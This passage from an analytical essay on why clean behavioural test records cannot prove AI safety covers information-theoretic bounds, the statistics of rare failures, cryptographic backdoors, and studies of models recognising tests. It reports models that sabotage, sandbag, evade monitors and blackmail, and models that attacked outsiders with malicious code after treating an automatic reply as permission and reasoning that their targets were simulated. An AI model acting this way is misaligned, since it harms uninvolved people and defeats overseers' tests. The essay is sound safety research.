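The theorem is all or nothing, but Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that comes in degrees. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a system is in testing or in use. The system can respond to the setting only through its context, so its actions cannot carry more information about the setting than the context does. Let I be the mutual information between context and setting, which measures how much the one reveals about the other. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action or group of actions. Then

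V ≤ √(2I),

with I in natural units. If the only clue in the context is a cue that indicates the correct setting 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V cannot exceed about 0.10. If the cue is correct 90% of the time, the ceiling rises to about 0.86. Once I reaches 0.5, the formula permits any difference at all.

Testers can reduce a system's room to behave differently under test by making their tests more like real use. But the bound is still far from establishing absence. A ceiling of 0.10 is compatible with a model that never plants a flaw under test but plants one in a tenth of its jobs for customers. To lower the ceiling to 1 in 10,000, testers would need the cue that distinguishes tests from real use to be correct no more than 50.005% of the time.

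The context also includes the task itself. Customers bring old, untidy programs with years of history, and test tasks that lack these features reveal that the setting is a test, even if nothing in them suggests an examiner. To measure how much the tasks reveal, testers need samples of real use, which they may not have before release. The theorem and the bound do not depend on how strongly today's models respond to such cues, which is a question for experiments.

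### Does the argument prove too much?

Philosophers of science have long observed that any finite set of observations fits many theories, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that his result builds on this idea. If that alone defeated a safety claim, nobody could certify a bridge, because passing every load test is consistent with collapsing later.

The objection holds against the theorem alone, which applies to bridges as much as to language models. But engineers also know why steel carries a load, and that knowledge rules out the steel responding differently to an inspector's lorry. Testers lack such knowledge about some products that contain software. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only while the test lasted, so regulators drew a false conclusion from repeatable tests. Language models can contain a similar switch, as the Llama experiment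 shows, and nobody yet understands their workings well enough to rule one out as engineers can for steel.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, and the objection applies to it with more force. A language model on its own does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, software that connects it to tools and outside memory, and the combined system can in principle carry out any computation. The paper concludes that nobody can decide, certify or enforce an agent's safety after the fact. It belongs to a line of work that draws on results such as Rice's theorem, under which no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property.

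A limit on procedures that must work for every program does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Krentsel and colleagues cite the operating-system kernel seL4 and the distributed-systems project IronFleet as real software with formal proofs. Such a proof can cover every execution that the assumed environment allows, including those nobody has run. But like a passed test, it is only as good as its written requirements and assumed conditions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* itself acknowledges that some guarantees remain possible when memory and time are finite, as they are for every real agent.

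Engineers have established some claims of absence about software by reasoning about the program instead of running it. This method requires a precise statement of the property, and it is hard to see how to state "has no hidden objective" precisely.

A narrower objection is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a model with one policy for tests and another for use is more complicated than a model with a single policy. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset was enough to produce his two-policy model, so training does not reliably exclude such models. This rebuts the claim that training cannot produce them, but does little against the more modest view that training seldom produces them unless somebody rewards switching between policies. On that view, a model that is safe in tests and unsafe in use is possible but improbable, and how improbable it is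 matters a great deal.

### What a pass does to a prior

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model is unsafe after it passes a test. These equal the odds before the test (the prior odds), multiplied by the chance that an unsafe model passes and divided by the chance that a safe model passes.

Take a prior of 5% that a model has a hidden tendency. If models with the tendency always pass the test and safe models do too, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. This is the theorem in Bayesian form: the test has cost money and changed nothing. Now take a test that catches 60% of unsafe models and raises no false alarms. An unsafe model passes with probability 0.4, so the probability after a pass is

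(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%. The second test is real evidence, though it removes rather more than half of the suspicion and not all of it.

If the testers repeat the test and each run has an independent 60% chance of catching an unsafe model, a second pass lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to about 0.8%, and a few more would make it negligible. But the 40% of unsafe models that passed the first time may have done so because their unsafe tendency never appears under the conditions of this test. Those models will pass every time, so the probability is still 2.1% after 10,000 repetitions. A long record is therefore strong evidence only if the successive tests could have caught different things.

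Testers also have to estimate the 60% catch rate, and for that they need models they know to be unsafe. They usually have to build some on purpose, and a planted tendency may be easier to find than one that arose in training. METR's doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals is, in these terms, doubt about the catch rate.

Defenders of behavioural testing can fairly say that nobody starts from ignorance. A developer knows what data it used and what behaviour it rewarded. If no stage of training gave the model any advantage from acting differently under test, a prior of 0.5% might be reasonable, and the 60% test would then lower it to about 0.2%. That is a respectable basis for a decision, but most of the reassurance comes from knowing how the model was trained. An outsider who knows less about the training and starts at 30% ends up at nearly 15% after the same test result.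 The test record cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how the developer made the model, so a developer who publishes only that record leaves out its best evidence.

### How many clean trials a bound needs

Suppose now that the tests match real use perfectly and no cue distinguishes the two, so the only remaining difficulty is that failures may be rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) sets out the basic arithmetic. If a system fails on each input independently with constant probability p, the chance of no failure in n inputs is (1 − p)^n.

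A clean record of n trials puts an upper bound on the failure rate. At the 95% confidence level, the bound is the failure rate p at which all n trials would pass only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is close to the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three, which is that after n clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

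| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | about 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 | about 300 |
| 29,960 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million | about 1 |

The coding provider's 10,000 tasks fall in the second row. If customers send the model a million jobs a day, the record is compatible with about 300 planted flaws a day, but also with none, because the bound limits the rate without estimating it.

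The rule of three requires the trials to be independent and to come from the same population as the real jobs. If testers generate 10,000 tasks from 100 templates, those tasks may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. For hidden tendencies, the indistinguishability argument puts the second condition in doubt, so the rule cannot be used to answer that argument.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a system run without failure for a time t. The chance that it survives a further time s is t/(t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should give it an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. For a 99% chance of surviving one more year, the observer needs 99 clean years.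 Stronger prior knowledge would improve these figures, but the evidence for it would again have to come from outside the record. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

Regulators need bounds rather than certainty, and for many claims testing can provide them. For example, checking that a coding model breaks fewer than 1 in 100 existing programs takes about 300 suitable trials, which any laboratory can run.

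For catastrophic harm the acceptable rate is far lower. If people use a model a billion times a year and a regulator will tolerate no more than one catastrophe in a decade, the tolerable rate is 1 in 10 billion uses. By the rule of three, establishing that bound would take 30 billion clean trials. The regulator still needs a bound, but testing cannot establish one that low, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would be far too high.

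### Rare in testing, common in use

The rule of three assumes that a failure is as rare in use as in testing. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) drops that assumption and considers a model that behaves safely except on certain "trigger" inputs, which are rare in the test set and common in use. This need not involve concealment. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in clear weather and sold to someone in a snowy region.

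His main result concerns a passive evaluator, who draws a fixed number of independent cases from the test set and observes only the outputs. Call the probability of a trigger in testing ε, its probability in use δ, and the number of tests m. Let L, the loss gap, be the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator has to estimate the model's average harm in use. Whatever method the evaluator chooses, the expected error in the worst case is at least

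(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

If the trigger rate in testing is 0.0001, the chance that none of 1,000 tests includes a trigger is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. If the trigger rate in use is 0.5 and the loss gap is 1, multiplying that chance by 0.125 gives an expected error of at least 0.113.

The formula rests on the fact that when no test includes a trigger, the evaluator sees the same outputs from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The safe model's harm in use is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5, so an evaluator who reports 0 is off by 0.5 if the model is unsafe. Reporting 0.25 gives an error of 0.25 in either case. Srivastava's constant is cautious, since this argument supports a bound about twice as high.

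If a trigger appears in 1 test in 10,000, running 29,960 tests lowers the bound to about 0.006, because the tests would almost certainly include a trigger. If ε is exactly 0, however, triggers never appear in tests, so the term (1 − ε)^m equals 1 for every m and the bound stays at 0.125 regardless of the number of tests. The sampling argument then becomes the indistinguishability argument, because no amount of testing can find the trigger.

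Real testers, such as red-teamers, often choose each input in light of earlier responses instead of sampling passively. For these adaptive evaluators, Srivastava's bound weakens to (εL/4) × (1 − mε), or about 0.00002 with the same numbers. That is some 5,000 times smaller than the passive bound and too small to matter in practice.

To defeat a clever tester, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that no strategy for choosing inputs beats guessing. This shrinks the bound, because triggers scattered at random are as rare in use as in testing, and the resulting model does hardly any harm. The theorem therefore leaves open how well a clever tester would do against triggers that are rare in the test set but common in use. In the car example, a tester could find the trigger just by thinking to test in snow.

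Srivastava restores a large gap against adaptive testers by using cryptographic functions that are practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever controls the model's inputs during use has the key and can make every input a trigger, while a tester without the key has essentially no chance of constructing one. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also fails if the tester can compute the function in the forward direction, since that is enough to construct a trigger.

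Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can build a model in which a tester with realistic computing power cannot find any input that reveals the hidden behaviour. Srivastava notes that the advantage lies with the party that trains the model in their result, and with the party that supplies its inputs in his. Both results matter to a buyer who distrusts a supplier, but they are weaker evidence about a developer who acts in good faith, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographically hidden behaviour by accident. Srivastava says that his bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical models behave this way.

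Srivastava also compares these black-box evaluators with one who can examine the model's internal workings, and concludes that such an evaluator escapes the limits. The comparison is uneven because he allows only the white-box evaluator to draw samples from real use, and those samples alone would have solved the black-box evaluators' problem. A standard inequality that he uses himself shows that measuring the harm in about 740 random samples from real use is enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. His own formula for the white-box method, with a very good detector of triggers, gives a figure of nearly 49,000. Both figures are sufficient rather than minimum numbers, so they do not show that looking inside is worse. But since samples from real use are enough without internal access, his theorem gives no reason to credit internal access for the escape.

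### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Testers who cannot find very rare failures by sampling could perhaps extrapolate from common ones. Software engineers tried this decades ago with reliability growth models. They tested a program until it failed, repaired the fault, tested again, and fitted a curve to the falling failure rate.

Butler and Finelli examined whether reliability growth models could support the reliability then expected of life-critical systems, which at its strictest meant a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Direct testing was impractical because a single unit that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 units running together would need 114 years. To assess the growth models, they used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure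 rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the fall well. Extending that line, they estimated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. Across the six programs, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

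Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli expected that cost would rarely allow more than ten units to be tested at the same time. If each job takes a minute, 10,000 copies of a model can finish 30,000 jobs in three minutes. But testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli pointed out often takes longer than producing it. With a coding model, this checking is the main expense, since a reviewer may need hours to decide whether a long program contains a deliberate flaw.

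Language models also allow a kind of extrapolation that older software did not, because they assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to estimate how likely a harmful response is, even when the model refuses in testing. Their method builds a tree of possible continuations of a response, up to a fixed length. An automated judge labels the end of each branch as harmful or harmless, and the method then calculates the total probability of reaching a harmful end. They applied it to four models and 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, and report that it can distinguish models whose measured rates of successful attack are identical. A tester who samples responses would need thousands of attempts to notice a harmful continuation with a probability of 1 in 10,000, while a calculation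 over the tree might find it from a single prompt.

This addresses the problem of rarity if the tester can see the probabilities and trust the judge, but only for the prompt being tested. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) shows how little a probability for one prompt may imply about another. A model was assigned the goal of avoiding a ten-minute shutdown and had a harmful action available. When the researchers asked it to choose by letter, the probability of the harmful option was below 1 in 1,000 in all ten versions of the prompt. They then kept the facts the same and changed only the closing instruction, so that the model answered in words or through a software tool. It took the harmful action in all ten written responses and all ten tool calls.

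Ten out of ten is a small sample, but a model that took the harmful action less than 74% of the time would produce that result in fewer than 1 in 20 such tests. The paper presents this conflict as an example of an average pattern, so other conflicts may show smaller shifts. In this one, the researchers had no rare failure to extrapolate from. The very low probability measured in the multiple-choice format was accurate, but it did not apply to the format in which the model could act.

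Extrapolation works when the failures testers have seen and the ones they fear come from the same process. A curve fitted to a coding model's common bugs may well predict its less common ones. It cannot predict flaws that appear only when the model receives no sign of review, because a different process produces them.

### The aviation comparison

Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without certainty, relying on probabilistic bounds, and defenders of behavioural testing often point to this. Seth and Sankarapu reply that these regimes work partly because engineers understand comparatively well how the products fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Engineers know the range of loads a wing will meet, but they have no comparable list of the situations that users will create for a language model.

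The reply is sound for wings but weaker for flight-control software, which physics does not constrain in the same way. Even so, the history of that software gives little support for relying on tests alone. Butler and Finelli, writing about aircraft control and other life-critical uses, concluded that statistical testing could not establish the required reliability. In *Design for Validation*, also from NASA Langley, Johnson and Butler argued that life-critical computing, including in civil air transports, demands rigorous mathematical methods of validation. They added that these methods are practical only if engineers design the system for them from the start, with few interacting components in each reliability model and simple patterns of failure.

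Butler and Finelli doubted that separately written versions of a program would seldom fail together, an assumption that software redundancy depends on. Engineers protect aircraft against worn-out hardware by installing several units and combining their outputs by vote, and the software equivalent is to have separate teams write the same program. Nobody can confirm by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates, because the experiment would take as long as testing the whole system, and trials with multiple versions of programs had given further reason for doubt. A developer who relies on one language model to check another's code faces the same question, with the added worry that the two models may have learned from much the same data.

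Aviation therefore offers some support for approving a system without complete certainty, but very little for approving one based on a clean test record. Johnson and Butler recommended choosing a design that people could analyse. Developers of language models choose the architecture and the training data, but training then sets billions of parameters that nobody designed to be analysable.

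## Whether real systems behave differently under test

A model that behaves safely only under test would leave a clean record, but it takes experiments to learn whether developers' actual models do this. People often run together three findings that bear on the question:

- *Recognition:* a model can tell a test from real use.
- *Stated awareness:* a model mentions, in its answer or its written reasoning, that it may be in a test.
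- *Changed behaviour:* a model acts differently because of signs that it is in a test.

Only changed behaviour undermines a test record directly. A careful driver may notice every speed camera and pass them all at the usual speed.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) quotes the conclusion of the International AI Safety Report 2026, the nearest thing to an official summary of the science, that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". The evidence that models distinguish between the two contexts is much stronger than the evidence that they alter their behaviour as a result.

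### Recognising a test

Researchers can measure whether models recognise tests by asking them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three big companies scored higher than its predecessors.

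Small differences between models mean little here, because the method affects the scores. Transcripts written by Claude models generally looked more like real use to every model that judged them. The identity of the writing model explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts, when it should have explained none. The wording of the questions also affected the scores, and a fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on recognition, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the study did not test.

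Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and tested it on benchmark questions and messages from real users. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7, though at some layers it did no better than chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had already reported such an internal distinction in models not trained to make it. Benchmark questions also differ from real chats in subject and style, so some of the separation may reflect those differences instead of recognition of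 a test.

Heidari and colleagues could examine two of the six models at each stage of training. The distinction was present before any fine-tuning and became clearer after the first round. Recognition therefore seems to come largely from learning to predict text, so a developer probably cannot prevent it just by keeping tests out of later training.

### Mentioning the test

How often models mention that they might be under test depends heavily on the model and the task. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended aims. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training. In AISI's sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility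 that it was being tested in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports much lower rates, with 11 of 15 models mentioning a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. Its experiments examined how models respond to cues about preferences, and such cues may look less like a safety test than an invitation to sabotage research does.

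Counting how often models mention testing can overstate their awareness of being tested. AISI counted any mention, however hypothetical, and the models it tested often went on to do the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

Counts of how often models mention being tested can also be far too low. In a later AISI study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of conduct rather than skill) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. Heidari and colleagues likewise found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark. The models were hardly more likely to mention testing on the prompts that the study's probe rated most test-like than on others.

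OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two terms that help to separate stated awareness from changed behaviour. "Metagaming" is reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. However, OpenAI currently measures metagaming through the model's written reasoning. According to the card, GPT-6 Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

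High rates of stated awareness alone can lead evaluators to withhold a verdict. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found more awareness than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its being aligned. That conclusion is sensible when a test result is hard to interpret, but it does not show that Astra would have behaved worse if it had not recognised the test.

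### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The most direct experiment changes a model's awareness of being tested, keeps the task the same, and measures its behaviour. Researchers can attempt this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it runs. Li and colleagues cite studies by Abdelnabi and Salem, by Hua and colleagues, and by Anthropic, in which strengthening or removing patterns linked to test awareness shifted safety-relevant behaviour. These studies are the best evidence that test awareness can change what a model does, but the patterns may also represent something else, such as caution, in which case steering would change both.

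Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the "test" side of their probe. Stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, although strong steering could damage a model so badly that it returned empty answers. They measured what the models wrote about being tested, so the experiment connects internal recognition to stated awareness but does not show whether behaviour also changes.

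For the most capable models, the evidence comes mainly from comparing runs. After Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during an AISI test in July 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread such behaviour was. Each scenario gave a model a cybersecurity challenge on which earlier attempts had failed. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and scanned its reasoning for statements that the results from its software tools were fabricated.

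| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which the reasoning stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

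Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness that would bias these figures in opposite directions. If a model treats its surroundings as simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test then overstates the danger. If it treats the exercise as a test of its alignment, it may hold back, and the test then understates it.

The second bias makes the improvement in Anthropic's models hard to interpret. Models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to reason that they might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. When they read Opus 5.5's reasoning in a reconstruction of the July incident, they found that suspicion of a test generally led to a decision not to attack. This suggests that the suspicion changed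 the model's behaviour. However, a more cautious model might both think of tests more often and attack less often, without one causing the other.

The same reconstruction showed that a model's stated reasons are also a poor guide to the causes of its behaviour. In the incident, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer of a real software project as a simulated persona. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 was continuing, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

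The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

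When a model misbehaves and writes that nothing around it is real, the evaluator cannot assume that it would have behaved well in a real setting. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its real internal use of models. Behaviour that a model reserves for simulations could therefore affect real people whenever the model mistakes real work for a simulation.

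The experiments establish that awareness of being tested can change how some models behave. They do not show how much this awareness contributed to any particular clean test record, and nobody has published an estimate for the newest models that a regulator could use to correct for it.

### Serious faults that tests have found

Behavioural tests have found many problems in models, but they would find few if models always behaved well when they recognised a test. Seth and Sankarapu cite *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Lynch and colleagues, which reports that models from several companies resorted to blackmail and leaking data when their goals conflicted with their situation. They also cite a later study in which better procedures for escalating problems substantially reduced the rate of blackmail. Developers can act on results like these whether or not the model recognised the test.

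*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, and the researchers switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block such activity. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the challenge in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

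The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often produced such behaviour. In 82% of those runs, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action. The only reply was an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. Adding a one-sentence rule to the instructions, that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. This result is useful for anyone writing instructions, but four attacks despite an explicit rule are still a concern.

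Astra often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as its justification. Some of its evidence was sound, since the simulation did contain mistakes, but some was wrong. In one case, it miscounted the 64 characters in a file's digital fingerprint as 63 and concluded that the fingerprint was fake. The researchers accept that simulation awareness may have raised the rate of attacks, but point out that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

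OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Both results could be correct, because AISI wrote scenarios likely to produce one kind of misconduct, while OpenAI drew on its employees' work, where a model rarely faces an impossible challenge with an apparent way out. A buyer who read only one of the two documents would have misjudged how general its finding was. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI revised it to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

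Test results can also affect what a company does with a model. Before the release, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. It then paused internal work that did not meet those safeguards and introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use. A model that recognises that it is being tested could pass these evaluations by behaving well only while they last. Recognition matters much less to a finding of capability, because spotting a test does not give a model the skill to break into a well-defended system.

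### Estimating how many faults the tests missed

A tester who finds twelve faults knows only that there were at least twelve. To estimate the total, testers need to know what share of faults they catch. They can estimate that share by having one team plant faults in a model or program and a second team look for them without knowing what they are.

Suppose the second team finds 40 of 50 planted faults, a catch rate of 80%, along with 12 faults that nobody planted. If the unplanted faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 12 / 0.8 = 15 of them, so the team missed about three. If they are only half as easy to find, the catch rate for them is 40%, so there were about 30 and the team missed about 18.

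The estimate is no help when the team finds no natural faults, because zero divided by any catch rate is still zero. The team instead has to work out how likely it was to miss any faults that exist. At a catch rate of 80%, it would miss a single fault 20% of the time and miss both of two independent faults 4% of the time. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence against two or more independent faults but much weaker evidence against one, and a single hidden objective is enough to be a problem.

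AISI's sabotage study shows why testers need planted cases. Souly and colleagues struggled to tune their automated grader because they had no confirmed example of sabotage, and its false alarms did not show how much sabotage it had missed. They could have estimated that by running the grader on transcripts with planted sabotage.

OpenAI has run a similar test on the systems that monitor its models. When instructed to, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks. The monitors therefore miss some misbehaviour, though a model following instructions to misbehave may leave different traces from one that misbehaves unprompted. A real incident gives some idea of the difference. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have failed to flag Mythos 5's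 conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Blind auditing games also test whether a deliberately introduced problem can be detected, by having teams search a whole model for a planted objective.

### Whether more realistic tests would help

If models respond to signs of testing, an obvious remedy is to remove the signs. Souly and colleagues distinguish signs that come from the environment, such as a software tool that returns implausible results, from signs that come from the task, such as a request to weaken a safety monitor.

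To measure how realistic the simulation was, they took records of AISI staff using a coding assistant, ran summaries of the same tasks through the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated version from each pair. Most models did worse than chance, and the best reached 62%. The information bound from the theoretical argument implies that a cue identifying the setting correctly 62% of the time would still allow a model's rate of misbehaviour to differ by up to about 24 percentage points between simulated and real use.

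The same simulation was less convincing when the tasks offered chances for sabotage. Models could usually tell those transcripts from real use, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate a test if models would meet the same tasks in real use, since the tasks would arouse the same suspicion there. This is a fair point about tasks that models already perform, but for tasks that companies have not yet given to a model, there is no record of real use to compare with.

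Later studies measure realism by a "win rate", the share of comparisons in which a judge mistakes the test transcript for the real one. A rate near 50% means that the judge cannot tell the two apart. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives a simulator the first message from each of 50 real sessions with a coding assistant, then compares each simulated session with the original. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions and checks whether the continuations are less convincing than the originals. A third of its comparison sessions contain real misbehaviour, so the judge cannot identify the test simply by looking for misbehaviour.

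A good win rate reflects the judge as well as the test, and the model under test may notice things that the judge misses. Even a test that starts from a real conversation keeps traces of the model that originally took part in it. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had the model under study rewrite them, but the original model's style still affected the ratings.

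Stated awareness is no better a measure of realism, partly because testers can filter it out. In AISI's sabotage tests, the model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again when the tested model mentioned a test. The last version would then contain fewer mentions, even if the tested model recognised the test just as well. Souly and colleagues expected the effect to be small, and report results for all versions as well as for the last one.

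Tests also have to become more realistic as models improve. For the Astra tests, AISI equipped its simulator with tools for the details it had been getting wrong and gave it more chances to correct its mistakes. Yet in 89% of Astra's runs in the later comparison of eight models, its reasoning still stated that tool results were fabricated.

For everyday work, more realistic tests can restore much of a test's value as a guide to how a model behaves in use. The coding provider from the earlier example could have its model continue a sample of real customers' jobs, with their permission, to learn a good deal about how often the model breaks their programs. It would learn less about hidden flaws in work that nobody reviews. Testers who want complete realism could connect the model to real systems, but this can put outsiders at risk. Mythos 5 had access to the real internet when it attacked people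 who had no part in the test.

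## What reproducing a result shows

Suppose a second laboratory runs the coding provider's 10,000 tasks and also finds no planted flaws. This makes the provider's record more credible. It may also add support for the claim about unreviewed work, depending on what the second laboratory repeated and what it changed. Researchers have several terms for these possibilities but do not agree on what the terms mean.

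### Four kinds of check

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results in separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. In measurement science, repeatability is how closely measurements agree when the same operator takes them with the same equipment in quick succession. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on how AI affects people's performance, adds robustness, which means that a result's conclusion holds under other justifiable analyses of the same data.

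| Term | What happens | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team runs the same test again | The provider reruns its 10,000 tasks the next day |
| Reproducibility | Another team uses the same model, tasks and scoring | A second laboratory reruns the 10,000 tasks |
| Robustness | A team analyses the same data in another defensible way | Reviewers re-examine the 10,000 finished programs with a different definition of a planted flaw |
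| Replicability | A team collects new data on the same question | A second laboratory writes 10,000 tasks of its own |

Reproducibility and replicability are harder to tell apart when testing language models. A laboratory that rescores the provider's saved programs is using the same data. If it gives the model the tasks again, the model may write different programs, which are strictly speaking new data. Most people would still call this rerun a reproduction, because the model, tasks and procedure are the same.

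Some disciplines have used the words with opposite meanings. In 2016 the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, used "replicability" for reusing the original researchers' materials and "reproducibility" for building new ones, the reverse of the National Academies' usage. The ACM has since swapped the two terms, in 2020 according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024). Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, keep the older sense. A regulator who reads that a safety result is "reproducible" may therefore not know whether somebody reran a script or did a new study with different methods.

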